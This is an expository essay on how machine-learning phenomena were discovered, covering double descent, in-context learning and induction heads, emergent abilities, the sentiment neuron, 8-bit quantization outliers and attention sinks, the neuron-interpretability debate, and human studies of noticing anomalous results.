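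Curth and colleagues' simplest case is Belkin's experiment with decision trees, which sort examples by a series of yes-or-no questions into end points called leaves. Belkin's team had measured size by the total number of leaves. They first grew a single tree until it fitted the data and couldn't usefully grow any more, then added leaves by averaging more and more full-sized trees. Curth's team varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. When they added leaves to each tree and kept the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U or fell and levelled off. Adding trees with a fixed number of leaves never increased the error. The peak appeared where the experimenters switched from growing a tree to adding more trees, and Curth's team could move or remove it by switching earlier.

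In linear regression, the same kind of change happens at the threshold without anyone choosing it. Minimum-norm regression on more features than examples is mathematically the same as a two-step procedure that first compresses the features into as many combined features as there are examples, without using the target values, and then runs ordinary regression on those. Past the threshold, extra features improve the compression but don't add weights to fit. When Curth's team controlled the two steps separately, they could produce several peaks, and got a second descent in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

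Curth and colleagues proposed counting effective parameters instead. All the methods they studied predict by taking a weighted sum of the training answers. To get the count, they square the weights used for each input, add up the squares, average these sums over the inputs, and multiply by the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, a method that copies the answer of the nearest example has one weight of 1 and counts as 10,000 parameters. A method that averages the answers of the ten nearest has ten weights of 0.1 and counts as 1,000. Measured this way on unseen inputs, models past the threshold have fewer effective parameters as they grow. When they plotted test error against this count, the double descent curve became U-shaped.

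Curth's team limited their claim to methods other than deep learning, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends their measure of effective parameters to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and reports the same decline past the threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that splitting error into bias and variance still works but variance rises near the threshold and then falls.

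The objection refutes the claim that classical statistics breaks down. It's strongest for the trees, where the experimenters introduced the switch themselves, and weaker for regression, where the peak arises from a standard method applied in the usual way. But it doesn't affect the practical finding. Someone who builds a network chooses its actual number of parameters and can work out the effective number only after training, and making a network bigger can improve it if it's near the threshold. Belkin's team had themselves written that the number of parameters doesn't necessarily reflect how well a model suits its problem, so the two sides are closer than "illusion", MIT Technology Review's word for Curth's view, suggests.

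### Who found it odd

Belkin and colleagues gave several reasons why double descent "may have been historically overlooked". Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, so they had no reason to plot error against model size. Researchers used random features to save computing time, which works only when there are far fewer features than examples. Fitting ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many image networks of the time had. Curth and colleagues add that statisticians traditionally measured error on the training inputs with fresh noise in the answers. On those inputs, every model that fits the data exactly makes the same predictions, so there can't be a second descent.

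A coarse choice of model sizes also hides the peak. Suppose someone with 1,000 examples tries 250, 500, 2,000 and 4,000 features under the conditions in the table. The errors are 0.33, 1, 3.5 and 4.08, which looks like a steady rise, although the error exceeds 10 between 500 and 2,000 features. Where large models do better, as in Belkin's networks, skipping the narrow peak instead makes it seem that a bigger model is always better.

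Regularisation can remove the peak. Ridge regression, with a well-chosen penalty on large weights, always beats the minimum-norm method in the isotropic model. A huge penalty forces every weight to zero, which gives an error of 5 in the example above, so the error with the best penalty is at most 5, even where the unpenalised error is infinite. Early stopping often has a similar effect, though Nakkiran's team found one case, ResNets on CIFAR-100, where the peak remained. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that these practices may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show double descent.

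All this explains why many people never saw the curve, but Loog's examples show that some did see it and published it. They noticed a different anomaly, though. If you expect more data to help, the odd part of the curve is the peak, which regularisation removes. The term "peaking" refers to this part, whereas "double descent" refers to the fall that follows. When Loog's group wrote to PNAS that the effect had not been overlooked, the journal printed a response, *Reply to Loog et al* (2020), subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon".

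The second fall in test error looked anomalous only to people who expected models past the threshold to do badly and had a reason to build them anyway. Few people had such a reason in the 1990s, but by 2018 many machine learning researchers were training networks that should have failed according to the textbook rule.

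## How in-context learning was found

In-context learning has a less dramatic history than grokking or double descent. A group at OpenAI suspected early on that language models could learn in context, and built larger models partly to test this.

A language model is trained mainly to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, in ordinary text. Given the line "h.o!u/s-e = house, r/i.v!e r = river, g!a/r.d-e.n =", a large enough model will usually write "garden". Nobody trained the model to strip stray symbols out of words. Its parameters don't change while it reads the line, so nothing it learned from the two examples carries over to the next prompt. Researchers call a prompt with several worked examples "few-shot", one with a single example "one-shot", and one with only an instruction "zero-shot".

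### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* introduced the model now called GPT-1 in 2018. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it, which meant training it further on labelled examples of each task they cared about. They focused on fine-tuning and examined why the first stage helped so much only in a short analysis near the end. One hypothesis was that the model had learned to do many of the tasks because doing them made it better at predicting text. To test this, they skipped the fine-tuning. To judge the mood of a sentence, for example, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Scores on tests of this kind rose steadily throughout training.

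A year later, this side analysis had become the main subject of *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models, from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion (GPT-2), on about 8 million web pages. Web pages contain many unintended examples of tasks. For instance, a writer may quote a French phrase and put the English in brackets, so a model that can translate will predict the bracketed text better. To make GPT-2 translate, the team filled the prompt with pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and left the last French half blank. This was already learning from examples in the prompt, although the paper describes its tests as zero-shot.

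The results were poor by the standards of the time. GPT-2 scored 11.5 on French-to-English translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest model scored no more than 1%. When the team put "TL;DR:" after a news article to prompt a summary, the output barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. However, removing the cue lowered the score by 6.4 points.

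Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, then trained eight models, the largest of which was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. They typically put 10 to 100 examples in a prompt. These are the few-shot scores of five of the models on three tasks:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Removing inserted symbols | SAT analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.1% | 30.5% |
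| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 4.2% | 40.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 11.0% | 51.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 27.3% | 53.5% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 67.2% | 65.2% |

The analogies are multiple-choice questions from an American college entrance exam, on which guessing gets 20% and applicants averaged 57%. The symbol task is the one in the "garden" example. GPT-3's score on it rose from 8.3% with an instruction alone to 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with a hundred.

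To check whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. They couldn't tell whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training, and suspected that this varies by task. It must have learned French during training, but it may well have learned the symbol task from the prompt. None of the models could spell words backwards, even with a hundred examples.

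### A bet with some surprises

The GPT-2 paper presents its central idea as a guess, "Our speculation is", and then states, "We test whether this is the case". The GPT-3 paper suggests that in-context learning might improve smoothly with model size, as language models' loss had, and calls this a hypothesis to test ("we test this hypothesis"). In its list of contributions, the paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would continue to improve, and Alec Radford with first demonstrating few-shot learning in language models.

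In-context learning was mostly the result of a bet rather than a surprise. Scientists can easily present a surprise as a hypothesis when they write a paper after getting their results, but here each idea was in print before the larger experiment that tested it. The GPT-1 paper contains the hypothesis that OpenAI tested more broadly with GPT-2, and the GPT-2 paper contains the first, weak results that OpenAI built GPT-3 to improve on.

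The GPT-2 team called the French translation result "surprising to us" because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data. They ran a language detector over the data and found about 10 megabytes of French that had slipped through, roughly one five-hundredth of what earlier work on translation without paired texts had used. They also say they were inspired by a 2018 finding from Liu and colleagues that a model trained to write Wikipedia articles also learned to translate names between languages.

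The idea of a network that learns how to learn was much older. Brown and colleagues note that their method resembles the one in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, which Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell published in 2001. In both, training adjusts the weights slowly over many tasks, and the network then adapts to a new task through its internal activity while the weights stay fixed. Earlier researchers had generally assembled the tasks on purpose, whereas GPT-3's tasks occurred naturally in its training text.

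Most of this discovery came from testing a prediction. The researchers expected scores without fine-tuning to rise, so they measured those scores and found that they did. Recognizing that the French score of 11.5 was surprising also required remembering what was in the training data.

### The bump in the loss curve

None of these papers explained how a model learns from its prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, approached the question through an irregularity in the training curve. Training loss normally falls more and more slowly, but in every model they studied with more than one layer, it briefly fell faster early in training, which left a small bump in the curve. Even a small visible bump suggests that the model's behaviour has changed very widely, because the loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and learning something as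 specific as arithmetic would hardly affect it.

They measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before the bump and about 0.4 afterwards. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. The change took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through for a large model, and the difference then stayed about the same.

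The team, at the AI company Anthropic, already had a candidate for the cause. In earlier work they had taken apart very small transformers and found what they named induction heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer that, at each token, looks back over the earlier tokens and brings information forward from some of them. An induction head works with a second head in an earlier layer to continue a pattern the text has already shown. Take the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs Dursley" appears and "Mrs" comes up again later:

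1. The earlier head attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for a token whose record matches "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. It copies "Dursley" forward and raises its score as the next token.

If B followed A earlier in the text, the heads predict B when A appears again. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so the team could test for it with repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

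The researchers scored the heads in saved copies of their models and found that induction heads formed in the same window as the bump and the rise in in-context learning. The predictions changed as the copying rule would suggest. The models got better at finishing "The Dursleys", which the passage repeats, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". The window didn't match any scheduled change in the training settings, and the bump also appeared in small models trained on different text.

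One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. That fits, since the rule needs two heads in sequence, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the design so that one layer would be enough. A head finds tokens by comparing what it is looking for with a list of numbers, the key, that belongs to each token. They mixed each token's key k with the key of the token before it:

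kⱼ ← s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learned its own mixing weight s, between 0 and 1, during training. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. The team also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In the simplest models, which had only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

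Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, invited by the team to comment, reported that his group reliably found the same pairs of heads in two-layer models. When they replaced the earlier head's attention pattern with one that always attends to the previous token, they recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head.

The evidence for large models is much weaker. The team didn't run the removal test on them and had only about 15 saved copies of each, so the timing is approximate. Models may learn at that moment to combine layers in general, with induction heads as just one result. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the team found heads that pass the random-token test and also do something less literal, such as matching words between English, French and German, but these are selected examples. The two meanings of in-context learning also describe abilities that scale differently. The 0.4-nat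 difference was about the same in small and large models, while few-shot addition went from 2% to 100% as models grew. Even if a late gain of 0.4 nats is harder to achieve in a better model, as the team suggests, copying alone doesn't explain why GPT-3 could add and smaller versions mostly couldn't.

### Jumps that come from the metric

The addition scores became part of a wider argument about emergent abilities, which *Agentic Large Language Models* describes as abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly past some size. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these sudden gains are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring.

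Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance of an exact match is then p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a model's per-token accuracy rises moderately, from 80% to 95%, its exact-match score on ten-token answers rises from 11% to 60%. Someone who sees only the exact-match scores will think that an ability appeared suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer's team replotted published results with continuous measures and got mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

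GPT-3's arithmetic tests also counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. As a rough illustration, suppose every sum of two two-digit numbers had three digits and errors in the digits were independent. The rise in accuracy from 11.9% with 6.7 billion parameters to 55.5% with 13 billion would then mean that the share of correct digits rose from about 49% to 82%. That is much less dramatic, but still a large step for a model twice the size.

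The objection is about how suddenly an ability appears and whether anyone could have predicted it, not whether the ability is real. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers and the smallest model couldn't, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The discovery of in-context learning didn't depend on a sudden jump, since the analogy scores rose fairly gradually. The objection also doesn't apply to the bump, because loss is a continuous measure and the bump appears during the training of a single model.

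Later studies found jumps in performance that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models with different random starting points on a task that required generalising to other lengths. The models fell into two clusters even when scored by a continuous metric, the loss on their worst token. Averaging such runs could produce a smooth curve even if each run changes sharply.

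*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticizes the statistics behind the objection. It considers four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula Schaeffer's team used to detect emergence gives this series 8.5, too low to count as emergence, although the last step is plainly a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where it finds that changing the metric doesn't smooth the curve.

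*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who explain the apparent new abilities differently, as a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. On that view, a larger model may seem to have acquired a separate new skill when it has instead become better at using the examples in its prompt.

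## How emergent features were found

A feature is a unit or a direction inside a network that responds to something identifiable. A unit is one of the numbers the network computes before its output, and a direction is a fixed weighted sum of several units. An emergent feature is one that training produced without anyone specifying it, as happened with the induction heads behind in-context learning. In 2017 a team at OpenAI looked for a network's representation of sentiment and was surprised to find nearly all of it in one unit. In 2022 another team found a handful of extremely large values inside large language models because a method of compressing the models had stopped working.

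### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever set out to build a network whose internal numbers would be useful for tasks it hadn't been trained on. Earlier such networks had learned from novels and did poorly at judging product reviews. The team suspected this was partly because novels differ from reviews, so they trained theirs on 82 million Amazon reviews.

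Their model was an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one character at a time and keeps a running summary of it, in this case 4,096 numbers. It trained for a month on four graphics processors, and its only task was to predict the next character. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the finished summary. Write hⱼ for the value of unit j after the network has read a review. The classifier computes

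score = b + Σ wⱼhⱼ

and calls the review positive if the score is above zero. Only b and the weights wⱼ are learned from labelled reviews.

When there were few labelled reviews, the classifier worked best with an L1 penalty, which adds λ · Σ|wⱼ| to the loss. The L1 penalty pushes small and large weights toward zero equally hard, whereas weight decay hardly changes small weights. L1 therefore drives the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero, and the classifier uses only the units whose weights remain nonzero.

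OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a sentiment classifier that, on one standard test, needed only 11 labelled examples to match an older method trained on 6,920. The team inspected the classifier's weights to find out why so few examples were enough. They noticed that it "used surprisingly few of the learned units", looked further, and found a single unit that predicted sentiment almost by itself.

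A cut-off on that one unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The distribution of the unit's values had two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive.

A unit can track sentiment without the network using it, so Radford and colleagues also tested the unit's effect by fixing it at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. At 1 the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced lines such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences. The team thought this might be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

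The unit was less useful on text other than short reviews of products and films. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, the full set of units reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below a classifier that used only common short sequences of words. Accuracy barely improved after the first ten or so labelled examples. *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a later re-examination of the unit, advises general caution about such interpretations, citing evidence that reliance on easily interpreted neurons may indicate overfitting.

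Nobody fully explained the sentiment neuron at the time. A reviewer's mood helps predict the next words, so a network that tracks it gets a lower loss. This explains why the network represented sentiment, but not why it did so in a single unit. The team suggested that the LSTM's update rule, which acts on each unit separately, might encourage this. They also pointed out that in 2015 Karpathy and colleagues had found units that tracked the position in a line or whether the text was inside quotation marks. The sentiment neuron was in that sense a larger example of a known phenomenon.

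### Why 8-bit rounding failed

The second discovery came from work on reducing the memory that language models need. These models usually store each number in 16 bits. Storing it in 8, a kind of compression called quantization, would halve the memory required. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to quantize models with many billions of parameters without making their predictions worse.

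The usual method turns every number in a group into a whole number from −127 to 127. If m is the largest absolute value in the group, a number x becomes

q = round(127 · x / m)

and the computer later recovers an approximation, q · m / 127. The recoverable values are therefore m/127 apart. If the largest value is 0.7, the steps are about 0.0055 wide and the rounding does little harm. If the group also contains a 60, the steps are about 0.47 wide:

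| Original value | Recovered, largest value 0.7 | Recovered, largest value 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.298 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.402 | −0.47 |

The 60 is unchanged, but three different values have become the same and a fourth has become zero. Such errors build up as they pass through the layers of a network.

Dettmers's team measured the damage as perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. These are the results with no rounding, with one scale m for each whole matrix, with a separate scale for each row and column being multiplied, and with the repair they eventually devised:

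| Parameters | No rounding | One scale | Scale per row and column | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 16.82 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

The 13-billion-parameter model is the best of the five without rounding, but it does worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter model when rounding uses one scale per matrix. In another family of models, which went up to 175 billion parameters, the larger models performed no better than chance after rounding.

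The team traced the failure to a few very large values. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the team calls each position in that list a "feature", whether or not anyone knows what it responds to. They call the features with these very large values "emergent" because they spread as models improve. They defined outliers as values of at least 6 that recur across layers and tokens. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens, they counted about 150,000 outliers, all in the same six positions.

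This explains why separate scales didn't help enough. In the matrix that the method rounds, each row holds one token's numbers and each column holds one feature. The outliers fill a few columns, so most rows contain at least one outlier, which stretches the scale for every other number in the row.

### The repair, and the work beyond it

Multiplying two matrices means adding up one contribution from each feature, so the computer can split the sum. Dettmers and colleagues put every feature with a value above 6 into a set O and calculated

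output ≈ Σ over features in O (16-bit) + s · Σ over all other features (8-bit)

where s undoes the scaling. Models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven outlier features, so more than 99.9% of the values could stay in 8 bits. For the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, the method cut memory use by a factor of 1.96. It could make models below 6.7 billion parameters slower, but those mostly fit on one processor anyway.

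The researchers also checked whether the outliers came from a software bug. The same pattern appeared in models trained with three software frameworks, and they ran the analysis in two programs. When they set the outlier features to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, and the largest share of attention on any one token fell from about 40% to about 20% on average. Removing seven random features instead raised perplexity by only 0.1%, which showed that the models depended on the outlier features.

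The outliers seemed to spread abruptly. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. But when the team plotted the same data against perplexity instead of model size, the rise was smooth. The apparent jump thus depends on the choice of horizontal axis, whereas Schaeffer's objection to emergent abilities concerned what to measure on the vertical axis. The jump is also based on comparing EleutherAI's 6-billion model with Meta's 6.7-billion one, which differed in more than size.

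A person or research agent who stopped once perplexity was back to normal could have made the repair without learning most of what the team found. The team call an understanding of the outliers "critical" for going beyond 6.7 billion parameters, and they did use it to choose which few columns to protect. Yet a parallel project, ZeroQuant, compressed a 20-billion-parameter model to 8 bits without loss by giving smaller groups of numbers their own scales, so a patch would have met the engineering goal at least up to that size. Even the repair that Dettmers's team chose required knowing only that values above 6 needed more precision. Removing the features and relating their number to perplexity helped explain why the models had such values at all, which the team didn't need to know for the repair.

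In his post *LLM.int8() and emergent features*, Dettmers (2022) recalls testing two pitches for the LLM.int8() paper at a conference, one about compression and one about the outliers. He concluded that compression research is like printers, which nobody cares about as long as they work, and he devoted most of the post to the outliers.

The 2022 paper cites several studies from 2021 that had already reported unusually large values in language models, including one by Kovaleva and colleagues that attributed them to the layers that normalise a network's numbers. The new work showed how these outliers change with scale and that they broke the compression.

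### Massive activations and attention sinks

Dettmers suggests that transformers use the outliers to switch other features off, though he warns that this part is speculative. Suppose a token's numbers are 0, 1, −60 and 4, and the next layer multiplies them by −1, −1, 1 and −1 and adds the results. The sum is −65, which becomes zero in a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero. If the third multiplier is −1 instead, the sum is 55 and stays positive. Because the outlier is always large and always has the same sign, a layer can remove a feature by changing the sign of one weight.

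Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried to make models handle endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. Predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping the first four tokens fixed the problem, even when the researchers replaced them with line breaks. An attention head uses softmax to divide its attention among the tokens it can see, so the shares always add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant. The heads had been putting their unneeded attention on the first tokens, which the team named attention sinks.

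Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, connected these sinks to a second kind of extreme value. Dettmers's outliers affect most tokens, but massive activations occur at only a few, such as the first token of a text, and can be many thousands of times larger than typical values. Setting them to zero ruined the model's performance, but setting them to their average across many texts did almost no harm, which suggests that they act as constants and carry little information about the text. Attention also concentrated on the tokens that had them. When the team trained small models with an explicit constant built into each attention head, the massive activations did not develop.

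Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, instead multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which could directly reduce the output when it wasn't useful. Models trained this way had far weaker attention sinks and much smaller massive activations. Both results support the view that the extreme values are largely a workaround for a head's inability to attend to nothing. They are weaker evidence about the outliers reported in 2022, which appear at most tokens and may have other causes.

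### Are single neurons meaningful?

The sentiment neuron was easy to interpret, but for several years most researchers thought it was an exception. One neuron in the image network Inception v1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used this example to argue that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate a model's activity into cleaner features.

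In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values count as separate poles) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

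The essay's main idea is that a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses often grow out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its responses were unrelated. Similarly, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detected a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

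The 90% figure is imprecise, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it depends on how many weak responses one counts and what qualifies as one job. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

More careful measurements support parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one part of a Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had research agents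 write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. The researchers concede that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responded to a question about password-cracking software and to another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, because the software is called John the Ripper. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another wouldn't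 count towards the 1%.

Being able to read individual neurons also doesn't make a whole model readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep active on every token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for every token, even if each has a clear description.

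The dispute also concerns how well the field checked its original anomaly. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit, or group of connected neurons, that introduced the idea of superposition. In it, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They published no other circuit like it, and Cammarata never saw another. The superposition account requires a later part of the network to recover the car feature from those neurons, but Cammarata now says that none does. If that is right, researchers spent years building tools to untangle networks partly because of one misread example. It wouldn't show that superposition never happens, and the 90% estimate still needs an independent test, which inneratom-ai plans to run.

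## How people notice odd results and rule out mistakes

Unexpected results are much more common than the famous discoveries suggest, and scientists usually assume at first that they are mistakes. The best evidence comes from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who spent a year in leading American molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings. In *How scientists think*, he explains that he used recordings because the scientists often couldn't remember afterwards how an idea had developed.

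### Unexpected results in working laboratories

In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues (2004) counted what happened to the results that scientists presented at 12 meetings in three of these laboratories. Their figures are the closest we have to a human baseline for judging research agents.

| What happened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
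| Result differed from the prediction | 223 of 417 | 53% |
| Scientists first blamed the method | 196 of 223 | 88% |
| Scientists followed the result up | 154 of 223 | 69% |
| The unexpected result came back | 84 of 154 | 55% |
| Scientists then explained it with theory | 51 of 84 | 61% |

When scientists blamed the method, they suspected, for example, that someone had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation straight away for only 27 of the 223 surprises. They told the researchers studying them that they were cautious because they knew how often methods go wrong. But they kept the odd results in mind, and when one recurred, they were five times as likely to explain it with theory as they had been the first time.

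The counts reflect the scientists' conclusions, which may have been wrong. Dunbar also chose these laboratories for their record of innovative work, so an average laboratory might follow up fewer surprises.

Dunbar found that whether scientists pursued a surprising result depended partly on when it came and what it contradicted. Early in a project, they ignored surprises that conflicted only with an auxiliary assumption, one they had made to get the experiment working, but paid attention to those that conflicted with a central assumption of the field. Late in a project, they paid attention to both.

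Colleagues mattered too. At four meetings of one laboratory, Dunbar counted 176 exchanges about 18 unexpected results, compared with 23 about 22 expected ones. At a meeting of another laboratory, a researcher drew 11 conclusions from new data on HIV, and colleagues narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of them.

Students also needed repeated evidence before they accepted a result that conflicted with a theory. Fugelsang and colleagues showed 32 students the records of patients who had taken a red or a blue pill, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness. Every student went through all the conditions, in random order. When students had first read a biological reason why the pill should work, their ratings were 2.03 points higher for strong evidence than for weak evidence. When they had read that it shouldn't work, the difference was only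 1.27 points. After 40 patients, the theory no longer had a statistically significant effect on how much the strength of the evidence changed their ratings.

### Missing a gorilla

Dunbar could count only the surprises that a scientist had noticed and brought to a meeting. To measure how often people miss an anomaly, an experimenter has to know it is there. The easiest way is to use a planted anomaly, a false or altered result inserted to see whether anyone catches it.

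In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) made up a dataset of the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a waving gorilla. They asked one group of students to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, and to report anything else they could conclude. They asked a second group only what the students could conclude from the data.

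| Group | Students | Missed the gorilla | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given three hypotheses | 19 | 14 (74%) | 5 (26%) |
| Given no hypothesis | 14 | 5 (36%) | 9 (64%) |

Yanai and Lercher wrote that students without a hypothesis were "almost five times more likely" to find the gorilla, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of students who found it was about 2.4 times as high without a hypothesis as with one. The result is also uncertain because there were only 33 students. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed it in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. They found that the data favoured the idea that hypotheses make people miss the gorilla over the idea that they make no difference, by a factor of about six. Someone who began by thinking the two ideas equally likely should therefore end up about 86% sure of the effect.

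In *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues objected that nobody explores data without a hypothesis, because any choice of what to measure or plot already reflects a guess about what matters. They also thought a gorilla was a poor stand-in for a discovery, because everyone recognises one at once and it has nothing to do with health data. A meteorologist who overlooks a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing of scientific interest. In their view, the three hypotheses drew attention away from the gorilla, much like a magician's misdirection.

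In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher replied that they had meant to test whether a hypothesis distracts people. They had used the gorilla only to find out who plotted the data, since plotting is how analysts notice clusters and outliers. By "hypothesis" they meant an idea that someone sets out to test, not every background expectation.

Their best example came from the work of one of their critics, the physiologist Denis Noble. His wife Susan Noble and two colleagues had measured a heart current that switched on in an unexpected way, which the laboratory called the "funny" current. They hadn't been testing a hypothesis about it, but they knew what normal heart currents look like. The finding led Denis Noble and Dario DiFrancesco to a new mathematical model of heart rhythm. Felin and colleagues answered in *Data bias* (2021) that data mean nothing until an observer brings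 questions to them.

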